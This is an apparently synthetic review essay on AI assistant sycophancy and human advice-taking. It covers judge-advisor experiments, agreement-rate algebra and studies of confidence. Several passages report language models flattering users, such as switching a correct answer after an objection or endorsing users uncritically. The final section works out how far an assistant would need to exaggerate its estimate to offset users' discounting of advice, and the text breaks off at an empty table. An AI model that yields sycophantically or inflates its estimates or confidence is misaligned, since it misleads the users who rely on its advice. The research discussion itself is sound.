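# How Much an AI Assistant Should Agree, Given How People Use Advice

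## The question and how advice-taking is measured

People use AI assistants as advisers. They ask a question they already have a view on, read the reply, and then decide for themselves. For example, someone writing a museum caption believes that the Suez Canal opened in the twentieth century and asks an assistant to confirm it. The assistant's own answer would be the nineteenth. It can give that answer, with more or less confidence, or agree with the user, who then decides what the caption will say.

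Even if the aim is a correct caption, an assistant may not do best by always giving its own answer, because the caption depends on what the user does with that answer. People usually move only part of the way toward advice, give extra weight to advisers who sound sure, and think less of advisers who disagree with them. A user may ignore an assistant that contradicts them, and may consult it less the next time. But an assistant that agrees too readily leaves the user's mistakes uncorrected. How often an assistant should agree therefore depends partly on the psychology of advice, which researchers studied long before chatbots existed.

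### What "agreeing" can mean

An assistant can agree with the user by reaching the same judgment, meaning that it would have given the user's answer about the canal without any hint of the user's view, or by endorsing the user's answer in its reply. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other, and the reply alone does not show whether that has happened. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that answers 5. If the user had said 6 and the model had answered 6, the reply would have had the same form. To separate the cases, they first check that the model gets the sum right when the prompt is neutral, because a model that repeats a wrong answer might simply not know the right one.

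Giving way after an objection is another distinct behavior. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) print an exchange in which GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model apologizes and switches to India, although the user gave no information about rice. Sharma and colleagues test this separately from questions in which the user mentions a tentative opinion at the outset. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also treat dropping a stated answer as its own behavior. The distinction matters in practice because the user has already seen the assistant's answer, and when the assistant gives way, they also learn something about how reliable that answer was.

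Any of this can be proper. When it is improper, it is called sycophancy, but researchers have had some trouble saying what makes it improper. Sharma and colleagues apply the word to a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, but this definition doesn't specify which ways are unwanted. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more specific definition, which requires a cue from the user, a shift toward that cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgment or of a correction that was due. Under this definition, warmth alone is not sycophancy, and an answer can be sycophantic without being false.

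Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat sycophancy as an error in weighing evidence. A user's assertion is information, and any reasonable adviser revises its view when it gets good information, but a sycophantic assistant gives the bare assertion more weight than it should. They judge this by the support available at the time, not by whether the answer proves correct, since good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a wild guess is sometimes right. They also note that the user is both the source of the claim and the audience for the reply, so an assistant could change its answer because it takes the claim as evidence, or only because the user will read the reply.

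Sycophancy is moving an answer further toward what the user believes or wants than the evidence warrants, whether or not the assistant has a motive. If the caption writer offers only a hunch and the assistant replies "yes, the twentieth century", that is sycophancy. The same reply might be a reasonable mistake if the writer had quoted a credible reference work.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system, usually citing Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge", who makes the decision, gives a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate.

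In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked thirty undergraduates fifteen questions about the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. For each question, they typed a best estimate and a range they thought 95% likely to contain the true year. They then saw each question again, with their first estimate next to an adviser's, and gave a final estimate. The adviser's estimate was a random draw from fifty that other people had given in an earlier study. The students never saw the correct answers. They earned a small bonus for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had good reason to use the advice well.

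The first estimate is what makes the measurement possible. Without it, nobody could tell a judge who followed the advice from one who had thought the same all along. With it, a single number describes how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In Yaniv's sample question, the judge's first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. If the judge settles on 1890, the weight of advice is (1890 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905), or −15 / −75, which is 0.2. A judge who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* that the formula treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the other two. Here the judge has put 20% of the weight on the adviser's estimate and 80% on their own first estimate.

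Whether 0.2 is too little depends on how good the adviser is. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and make their errors independently, the best weight is 0.5, a simple average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the Suez example, the canal opened in 1869, so the judge's first estimate was 36 years too late and the adviser's was 39 years too early, but their average is off by only a year and a half. The judge's final estimate of 1890 is off by 21 years. The weight should be above 0.5 for an adviser more accurate than the judge, and below 0.5 for a less accurate one. Egocentric discounting is the habit of giving advice less weight, relative to one's own opinion, than its accuracy warrants.

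When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop those cases. This is a problem for a study of agreement, because the dropped cases are the ones where the adviser agrees with the judge. Averages can also mislead, since a mean weight of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way to the advice, or from people who adopt it three times in ten and otherwise ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu model each judge as having some probability of declining the advice, adopting it or compromising.

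When a question has only two possible answers, people can't move partway toward the advice, so experimenters measure confidence as well. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more. Participants marked a scale running from complete certainty in the left box to complete certainty in the right, heard a recorded adviser, and marked the scale again. This scale can also measure the effect of an adviser who agrees with the participant.

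Yaniv's advisers gave their estimates before the judges took part, and the advice was drawn at random from those estimates, so it could not be tailored to flatter a judge. This is an important difference from a chat with an assistant, which has usually read the user's opinion before it replies.

The weight of advice measures how much a person listened, but not whether listening helped. Measuring that requires scoring the final decision. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) do this for what they call the AI-as-advisor approach, in which the AI recommends and a person decides. They measure joint accuracy, which is how often the person's final decision is correct. Joint accuracy can differ a lot from the assistant's own accuracy, because users can reject correct replies and recognize wrong ones.

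### How often an honest assistant agrees

To judge whether an assistant agrees too much, we need to know its honest agreement rate, which is how often it would agree if it formed its own judgment and always reported it. For a question with two possible answers, we can calculate this rate with one line of algebra.

Let *a* be the probability that the user's first answer is right, and *b* the probability that the assistant's is, and suppose that they judge independently. They can agree by both being right, which has probability *ab*. They can also agree by both being wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give. So

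honest agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Pescetelli and Yeung give this expression for a judge and an adviser. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use it in *Beyond accuracy* for the overlap expected by chance between any two observers, human or machine.

If a user is right on 70% of two-choice questions, an assistant is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they will agree 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Out of 100 questions, on average, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, and the assistant is right on 24 of those.

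Before it learns the user's view, the assistant should be 80% confident. Once it learns that the user disagrees, its confidence should drop to about 63%, because it is right in 24 of the 38 cases where they disagree. An assistant that sounded less sure at that point would be updating correctly, but one that switched to the user's answer would be sycophantic, because its own answer is still more likely to be right. If the user were right 90% of the time, the user's answer would be the likelier one, and switching would be sensible.

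Now make the assistant perfect, so that *b* = 1. The second term vanishes and the first becomes *a*. A perfect assistant agrees with the user exactly as often as the user is right. With the 70% user that means agreeing 70% of the time, which is more than the weaker assistant did. Other users give other figures:

| User's accuracy | Agreement with an assistant that is right 80% of the time | Agreement with a perfect assistant |
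|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 90% | 74% | 90% |

The first row is plausible because people can do worse than a coin flip on questions where a popular misconception leads to the wrong answer. On those questions, a better assistant agrees with them less.

So no single agreement rate can be right for every user. If a developer fixed a perfect assistant's rate at 70%, then in every hundred questions it would have to dispute at least 20 correct answers from the user in the bottom row and endorse at least 30 wrong ones from the user in the top row. A high rate is also not in itself a sign of flattery. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two independent judges who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of questions.

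The formula assumes that each question has two options and that the user's and assistant's errors are independent. With more than two options, both can be wrong in different ways. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, handle this by spreading the errors evenly, which divides the second term by the number of wrong options. With four options, the 62% becomes 58%. The independence assumption is less safe, since users and assistants may well have picked up the same errors from the same sources. Depending on how far their mistakes overlap, a 70% user and an 80% assistant could honestly agree on anything from 50% to 90% of two-option questions. The result for the perfect assistant holds even with more options or overlapping errors, because an assistant that is never wrong can only agree with a user who is right.

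All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. There is one for what year the canal opened, but there may not be one for whether the caption should be playful or plain. The better caption depends largely on what the user prefers, so going along with that preference is not giving way to an error. Many questions mix the two kinds. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city can be wrong about rents but hardly about how much they would miss their friends, so accuracy is the right measure only for the rents.

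Researchers can measure sycophancy even on questions that have no answer to check against. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat a user's opinion as evidence. They ask a model for a probability, then add an opinion attributed either to the user or to an unnamed third party. If the model's probability moves further when the opinion is the user's, they count the extra movement as sycophancy. They apply the test to moral judgments and cultural acceptability, among other questions. The test can detect whether an assistant gives its user's opinion extra weight, but it can't establish whether the user went on to decide well.

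## How far people move toward advice

People move, on average, about 39% of the way toward the advice they receive. The figure comes from a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023), who pooled 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) reports that an earlier review put the figure lower, at 20% to 30%.

The weight people give advice depends most on how good the adviser seems. Participants moved 48% of the way toward advisers who seemed good, 37% toward neutral ones and 32% toward those who seemed poor. The last two figures are not statistically distinguishable, so people seem to treat an unknown adviser much like a bad one. These categories reflect what participants read about the adviser. Bailey and colleagues could establish how accurate the advice was for only 35% of the effects.

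The type of question also matters, at least when people know little about the adviser. In that case, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. The second group mixes stock forecasts, which turn out right or wrong, with ratings of a service, which don't. Still, users may follow an AI assistant most readily where it has the least basis for claiming to know better than they do.

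The true average is probably below 39%. Bailey and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with studies that reported low weights apparently missing from the literature. Researchers also usually score a move away from the advice as zero, which hides any cases where advice backfired.

### What moving too little costs

Averaging helps when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as they did in the Suez example. If they fall on the same side, the average is off by the mean of the two errors, which is no better than picking one at random.

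A short calculation shows how much a user gains. Suppose that neither the user nor the assistant leans consistently high or low. Let σᵤ be the standard deviation of the user's errors, σₐ that of the assistant's, and ρ the correlation between them. If the user moves a share *w* of the way toward the advice, the final error has variance

(1 − *w*)²σᵤ² + *w*²σₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσᵤσₐ

and this is smallest when

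best *w* = (σᵤ² − ρσᵤσₐ) / (σᵤ² + σₐ² − 2ρσᵤσₐ)

When the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the best weight is σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₐ²). Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive this version in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*.

If a user's errors have a standard deviation of 10, an assistant's have one of 5, and the two are independent, the best weight on the assistant's advice is 100/125, or 0.8. The table gives the typical final error (the square root of the variance) at several weights, for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.5.

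| Weight of advice | Typical error, independent errors | Typical error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the advice) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.39 (the average in experiments) | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 (simple average) | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (adopts the advice) | 5 | 5 |

When errors are independent, a user who moves the usual 39% of the way toward the assistant's answer gets about two thirds of the available improvement. Moving 39% would be right if the assistant's typical error were 12.5, somewhat larger than the user's own. But the assistant is twice as accurate as the user, so the user is giving its advice too little weight.

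Improving the assistant does little to fix this. If the user keeps moving 39% of the way, even a perfect assistant only reduces the typical error from 6.4 to 6.1, because nearly all of the remaining error is the user's own. Users could give better assistants more weight, but *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which the weight people gave an algorithm's prediction depended only weakly on how informative it was compared with their own forecast.

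On these numbers, an assistant that shifts its advice toward such a user's estimate leaves the user with a larger error than if it had given its own. If the assistant reports a figure halfway between the two estimates, the user moves 39% of half the distance, and the typical error rises from 6.4 to 8.1. The user would have to give the halfway figure twice the usual weight to do as well as with the assistant's own estimate.

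A similar problem affects an assistant that isn't trying to please the user. If its errors and the user's are independent, an assistant that learns the user's estimate should move its own best guess a fifth of the way toward it, because the user's estimate is evidence. But if the assistant reports only this blended figure, the user will blend it with their first estimate and so count their own opinion twice. The typical error is then about 7.1. The assistant could avoid this by reporting the estimate it made before considering the user's, or by giving both figures and explaining the difference.

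If the user's and assistant's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice in the example is 1. The user's own estimate then adds nothing, and moving only 39% of the way toward the advice adds more error than before. If the user and assistant are equally accurate, the best weight stays at 0.5 however much their errors overlap, but combining their estimates helps less as the overlap grows.

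The formula also assumes that errors center on zero. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus a constant bias and random error, and note that averaging reduces the random error. If both parties share a bias, no weight between 0 and 1 will remove it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found something like this on a Norwegian game show, where contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in a day. Contestant and adviser erred in the same direction on 117 of 147 questions. The contestants' final answers were off by 22% of the scale on average, about the same as if they had ignored the advice, and a simple average would have been off by 21%. Users and AI assistants who have learned from the same sources could well have this problem.

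*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) reports three experiments in which good advice also improved people's first estimates on later questions of the same kind. For example, someone who has seen good estimates of the distance between two capitals gets a better sense of how far apart other capitals are. A calculation about a single estimate leaves out this benefit, and an assistant that merely repeats the user's figure can't provide it.

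### Ignoring, averaging and adopting

Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that few people move 39% of the way each time. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary of four experiments, people chose one estimate outright in close to half of cases, took a simple average in about a fifth, and settled on some other mixture in the rest.

When people choose between their own judgment and the advice instead of combining the two, they mostly keep their own. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite laboratory studies in which participants rejected the advice completely between 25% and 60% of the time and adopted it completely 2% to 13% of the time.

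In the decline, adopt or compromise model described by Himmelstein (2022), only people who compromise choose how much weight to give the advice. The average weight is therefore the share of cases in which people adopt the advice, plus the share in which they compromise times the average weight when they do. In a made-up example where people declined 40% of the time, adopted 8% of the time and otherwise moved 60% of the way toward the advice, the average weight would be 0.39.

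In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues applied a model of this kind to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a lot across studies and people, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues proposed a similar two-stage account, which they call the activation-integration model. They gave crowdworkers questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, and had them mark their confidence on a slider before and after advice. Participants moved the slider noticeably in only 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the supposed source of the advice. People who were unsure of their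 first answer were more likely to move it.

The mixture affects accuracy. If the user has a typical error of 10 and the assistant has one of 5, as before, and their errors are independent, a user who always moves 39% of the way toward the advice has a typical error of 6.4. A user who adopts the advice fully on a random 39% of questions and ignores it on the rest has a typical error of 8.4, although the average weight is the same. That user would do better to adopt the advice mainly on questions where their own estimate was bad. People who tend to choose therefore need to recognize when the assistant is right, and trusting it more on every question is only a rough substitute.

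It also means that an assistant can't count on a correction having a partial effect. A caption writer who has the wrong century for the opening of the Suez Canal can't move halfway toward the right one, and will print the mistake if they decline the advice.

The game show is an exception to this pattern. Its contestants, who could win up to about $10,000, gave advice an average weight of 0.58. They rejected it outright only 12% of the time and adopted it 22% of the time. The amount at stake in the final round had no relation to the weight they gave advice, so the money may not explain the high average. Other features of the show may have mattered. Contestants had asked for the advice in public, often from friends or celebrities in the studio, and the questions were strange enough that few people could have felt sure of their answers. About a third of the time, the advice was an average of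 many viewers' answers, which would normally deserve a weight above 0.5. The show suggests that the laboratory average may not carry over to very different settings, but it doesn't establish that people stop discounting advice when a decision matters.

### Near and distant advice

In his experiments on historical dates, Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. Taken alone, this finding might be a reason for an assistant to keep its corrections small.

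Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found a more complicated pattern. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated airline distances between European capitals. They believed their advice came from a high-ranking earlier participant, but a computer produced it by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students kept that estimate about 80% of the time. As the gap grew, the weight they gave the advice rose steeply, then declined slowly. Close advice made students more confident, so the low weight they gave it was hardly a sign of distrust.

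For an assistant, how far users move in absolute terms matters more than the weight they give the advice. The students gave more distant advice less weight, but the weight declined too slowly to cancel out the larger gap, so they still moved further. This again counts against softening an honest estimate to make it more acceptable.

People probably move toward advice only up to a point. *Context of advice*, Jaquiery's review of the field, cites experiments in which people heavily discounted advice that seemed unreasonable, and one in which they generally ignored advice very far from their own estimates. But Hütter and Ache (2016) found in *Seeking advice* that people gave distant advice more weight. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers generate the advice. Schultze and colleagues calculated it from each student's own estimate, so students could not tell from a large gap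 who was wrong. In ordinary use, a large gap means that at least one party has made a serious mistake, and a sensible user would want to know which.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger's influential explanation for why people discount advice is that they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, an assistant could reduce discounting by explaining its reasons. Researchers have tested this explanation by secretly swapping the labels, so that participants see the adviser's estimate as their own earlier answer and their own estimate as the advice. If the explanation is right, participants should still favor the number they came up with, because their reasons support it. But in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues that Jaquiery reviews, people gave more weight to whichever number was labeled as their own. A similar swap by Harvey and Harries counts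 against the idea that people are simply anchored to the first number they thought of.

Another explanation is self-regard. People often think they are better than average, and confident people do take less advice. Self-regard surely explains some discounting, but Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, concluded that neither it nor people's access to their own reasons adequately accounts for the effect. According to Jaquiery, people in Soll and Mannes's experiment gave advice less weight than even their own ratings of who was better at the task would justify. Participants also tended to average when combining two other people's estimates, but often ignored advice when revising their own. They evidently could average, and they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

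Jaquiery suggests instead that discounting advice is reasonable caution. An adviser may be careless, may have different goals from the person they advise, or may express themselves misleadingly. In a laboratory experiment with honest advice, caution makes people less accurate, but they bring habits from everyday life, where advice is less reliable.

Jaquiery's *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations to see whether a habit of discounting advice could evolve. Each agent made 60 decisions by combining its own estimate with another agent's. Offspring inherited the weight their parent gave to each estimate, and more accurate agents tended to have more offspring. When advisers are honest and equally able, agents do best by weighting the two estimates equally. But when advisers gave wildly misleading answers only 0.6% to 0.9% of the time,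 agents evolved to put 70% to 80% of the weight on their own estimates, close to what many experiments find in people. Advice that was always honest but about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates had the same effect. Agents even evolved to discount advice when everyone was honest and equally able but some expressed more confidence than others for the same degree of certainty.

The simulated agents could not recognize absurd advice or learn whom to trust. People can do both, so misleading advice would have to be more common in real life to have such a large effect. The simulations show that discounting advice could have been useful, but they do not show that this is why people do it.

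Jaquiery's experiments provide more direct evidence, though from few participants. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, 17 people estimated dates with help from two advisers. They were told that one would always do their best and the other might sometimes mislead, but a computer generated both advisers' answers in the same way. Even among answers they rated as honest, participants gave the supposedly trustworthy adviser a weight of 0.67 and the suspect one 0.48. A second experiment, with 46 people and two groups of advisers, found weights of 0.55 and 0.44. Two further experiments tested whether people take more advice once they know how an adviser expresses confidence, and found no support for the idea.

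Caution fits the label-swapping results well, because it depends on where an opinion comes from and not on the reasons behind it. But a preference for one's own opinion would fit them too. If caution is a large part of the cause, an assistant could lead people to give its advice more weight by being reliably honest. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they changed what people were told about the adviser without changing the adviser's record.

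### Whether AI advice gets more weight than human advice

Some earlier studies found that people avoid advice from algorithms, while others found that they prefer it. Vodrahalli and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They gave participants identical advice, labeled as coming either from an AI or from other people. On tasks where participants thought an AI would do better, such as dating a painting, the AI label made them about six percentage points more likely to move toward the advice. On detecting sarcasm, where they thought people would do better, the AI label made them about six points less likely to move. Once people had decided to move, the label made no significant difference to how far they went.

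These beliefs are several years old, and users today may well expect an AI to recognize sarcasm. The general point, that the label's effect depends on what people expect of the adviser on a given task, is more likely to last. Among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion, the label made practically no difference. They changed their response about 30% of the time with either label.

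When people do take advice from an AI, they seem to move toward it about as far as in other studies of advice. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a study by Pálfi and colleagues in which family doctors gave a cancer-risk algorithm a weight of 0.54, close to the 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisers who seemed good. Choi and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed them either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from 2024 OpenAI models. About 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried through to people's final choices. Responses again varied around the average. Of the participants, 81% revised their choice, and 95% of those moved toward the advice, by about half the suggested amount. A short written rationale had no detectable effect on how far people moved. The experiment did not compare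 AI with human advisers, and how much risk to take with a pension is partly a matter of preference.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, compared AI and human advice in live conversation. Participants chatted with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, or received no advice, and then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the chatbot as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant.

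The chatbot and the human advisers recommended almost the same amounts when they named one, about £36 to £37, so the donations are weak evidence that people like AI advice but don't act on it. The chatbot also seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to. When the experimenters asked it to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, against 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. There is no correct way to split a prize, so going along with the participant was not necessarily a mistake. But when advice is close to what people already want, they have little room to move toward it, however willing they are to follow it.

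## Stated confidence, and whether overstating it can offset discounting

Users who give an assistant's advice too little weight lose some of the accuracy it could add. People follow confident advisers more, so an assistant that sounded surer than it was might offset this discounting. The temptation to exaggerate is greatest when the assistant disagrees with the user, because an honest assistant should become less confident when it learns of the disagreement, and so it sounds least sure when it has something to correct. Whether exaggeration would help depends on why people respond to confidence and how they react when a confident adviser turns out to be wrong.

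### When confidence persuades

In 2004 Price and Stone gave the name "confidence heuristic" to the habit of assuming that a more confident adviser is more accurate. The habit is often sensible, because someone who knows when the Suez Canal opened will usually sound surer than someone who is guessing, and the listener may have nothing else to go on. But anyone can sound confident, so confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Price and Stone's participants compared two stock forecasters who always predicted the same direction, one of whom was overconfident by 15 percentage points. They preferred the overconfident forecaster, even though they saw how the stocks turned out.

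Experiments on witnesses gave a different result. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, asked people to judge a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's account, participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

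MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by proposing that listeners assume confidence is a good sign of being right when they have no other information. Once listeners can compare an informant's confidence with the facts, they look at calibration, the match between the two. In the experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six took account of confidence and of accuracy, but only adults took account of calibration.

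In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by varying how easily people could discover an adviser's errors. In their first study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was about 95% or about 30% confident on average, and for the first five photographs was either always right or always wrong. Participants learned the true weight each time. On a five-point scale, they rated accurate advisers 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if unsure. They rated inaccurate advisers 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if unsure, so unjustified confidence hurt an adviser's reputation.

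The second study had 377 participants in three groups. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, one got none, and one could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. The table shows the average weight of advice in each group.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 |

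The difference between confident and unsure advisers was statistically significant in the other two groups, but not when feedback was free. Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. These weights are well above the usual 0.39, partly because participants believed the adviser had better information. Sah and colleagues also ignored the direction of each change, so a move away from the advice counted as a move toward it.

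Feedback may also explain Price and Stone's result. Sah and colleagues point out that the two forecasters were right on 18 of 24 trials, so the bolder one looked better most of the time. Participants would have had to compare confidence with accuracy over many trials to notice the exaggeration, and had little incentive to.

People also punish overconfidence less when it isn't tied to a claim that can be checked. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments comparing confident and cautious people, who expressed themselves either in words or through manner, such as tone of voice and posture. Confidence helped at first in both cases. After participants learned that the person had performed poorly, they thought less of someone who had claimed confidence in words than of someone cautious. But they still preferred someone who had only acted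 confident, unless the manner was clearly tied to a checkable claim. An AI assistant's fluent prose can likewise sound assured without stating how sure the assistant is. If the same pattern holds for AI, users will hold a wrong answer against an assistant more if it said "I am 95% sure" than if it stated the answer flatly.

Most users of an assistant are closer to the groups with no feedback or costly feedback. The caption writer will probably not hear that the date is wrong unless a visitor complains, and looking up the date takes effort. Users will therefore often not find out whether an assistant's confidence was justified.

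### Confident wording from language models

Language models sometimes express certainty when they are wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to express how sure they were. When GPT-4o used a strong expression such as "I am 100% sure", its answer was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. When the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, sounded certain, it was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% in German.

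Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but this gave users little protection, because the same people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English.

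Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often a strongly worded reply is wrong and the user relies on it anyway. For GPT-4o this comes to 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The experiment measured only reliance, so it doesn't show whether users ended up with more correct answers. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so relying on them can be reasonable for someone who has no idea of the answer and no easy way to look it up. Newer models may be better calibrated, so the findings about people are likely to stay relevant for longer than the error rates.

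An assistant may not need emphatic language to sound confident. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work, led by Kaitlyn Zhou, in which people relied on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response that was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). On average, participants moved toward the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain responses led to significantly more reversals of position than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not. These results suggest that emphasis adds little, but they don't establish that it is worse than a plain statement, because Wu and colleagues compared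 both with hedged wording. Responses with more facts, sources and statistics also led to more reversals.

On the factual claims, participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read the responses. But the AI was always right on these claims, so any wording that moved people toward its answer would make them more accurate. The experiment doesn't measure how much confident wording misleads people when the AI is wrong. On the opinions, the AI supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half, so agreement with the AI started at 50%. It rose to 65% after participants read the responses. These questions have no right answer, so a confident tone can't be a sign of accuracy, and no feedback will show people that the confidence was unjustified.

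In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with links, a web search, and answers from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong half the time. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, either as shading on each word, as a score for each step of the argument (a "relation"), or as one score for the whole answer.

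| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Per word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Per relation | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Shading the words increased agreement with the AI about equally for correct answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses canceled out. Scoring each relation left people less sure of their own answers, yet they searched the web on only 25% of questions, compared with 34% when they saw no uncertainty information. The researchers deliberately kept the model's own scores, which were often too high, even for wrong answers, so better scores might have helped people more.

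Some evidence for this comes from simpler tasks. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than $100,000, with help from a model that was right on 75% of the cases. Showing the model's confidence was enough to improve joint accuracy, while adding explanations mainly improved people's understanding of the model. The model was at least 80% confident in half of the cases and at most 65% confident in the rest, so its confidence could help people decide when to follow it.

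Users need to know which answers to doubt, and they can't learn that from a general warning that lowers their trust in all of them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a structured account of the risks of using language models for health information, while others saw only a standard disclaimer. The fuller account reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. The experiment did not measure whether their decisions improved.

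### Exaggerating to offset discounting

Suppose that a user's first estimate is 100 and the assistant believes the answer is 140. If the best weight on the assistant's advice is 0.8, as in the earlier example, the user should end at 132. A user who applies the average weight of 0.39 ends at about 116 instead. To bring this user to 132, the assistant needs to report a figure *r* such that

100 + 0.39 × (*r* − 100) = 132

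This gives an *r* of about 182. In general, the assistant would have to multiply the gap between the two estimates by 0.8/0.39, or about 2.05.

If every user always moved 39% of the way, this would reduce the typical error from 6.4 to 4.5, the lowest any weighting can achieve. But 39% is an average over people who behave very differently, and the assistant can't predict how far a given user will move.

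| Weight the user gives the advice | Final estimate after an honest report of 140 | Final estimate after a report of 182 |
|---|---|---|
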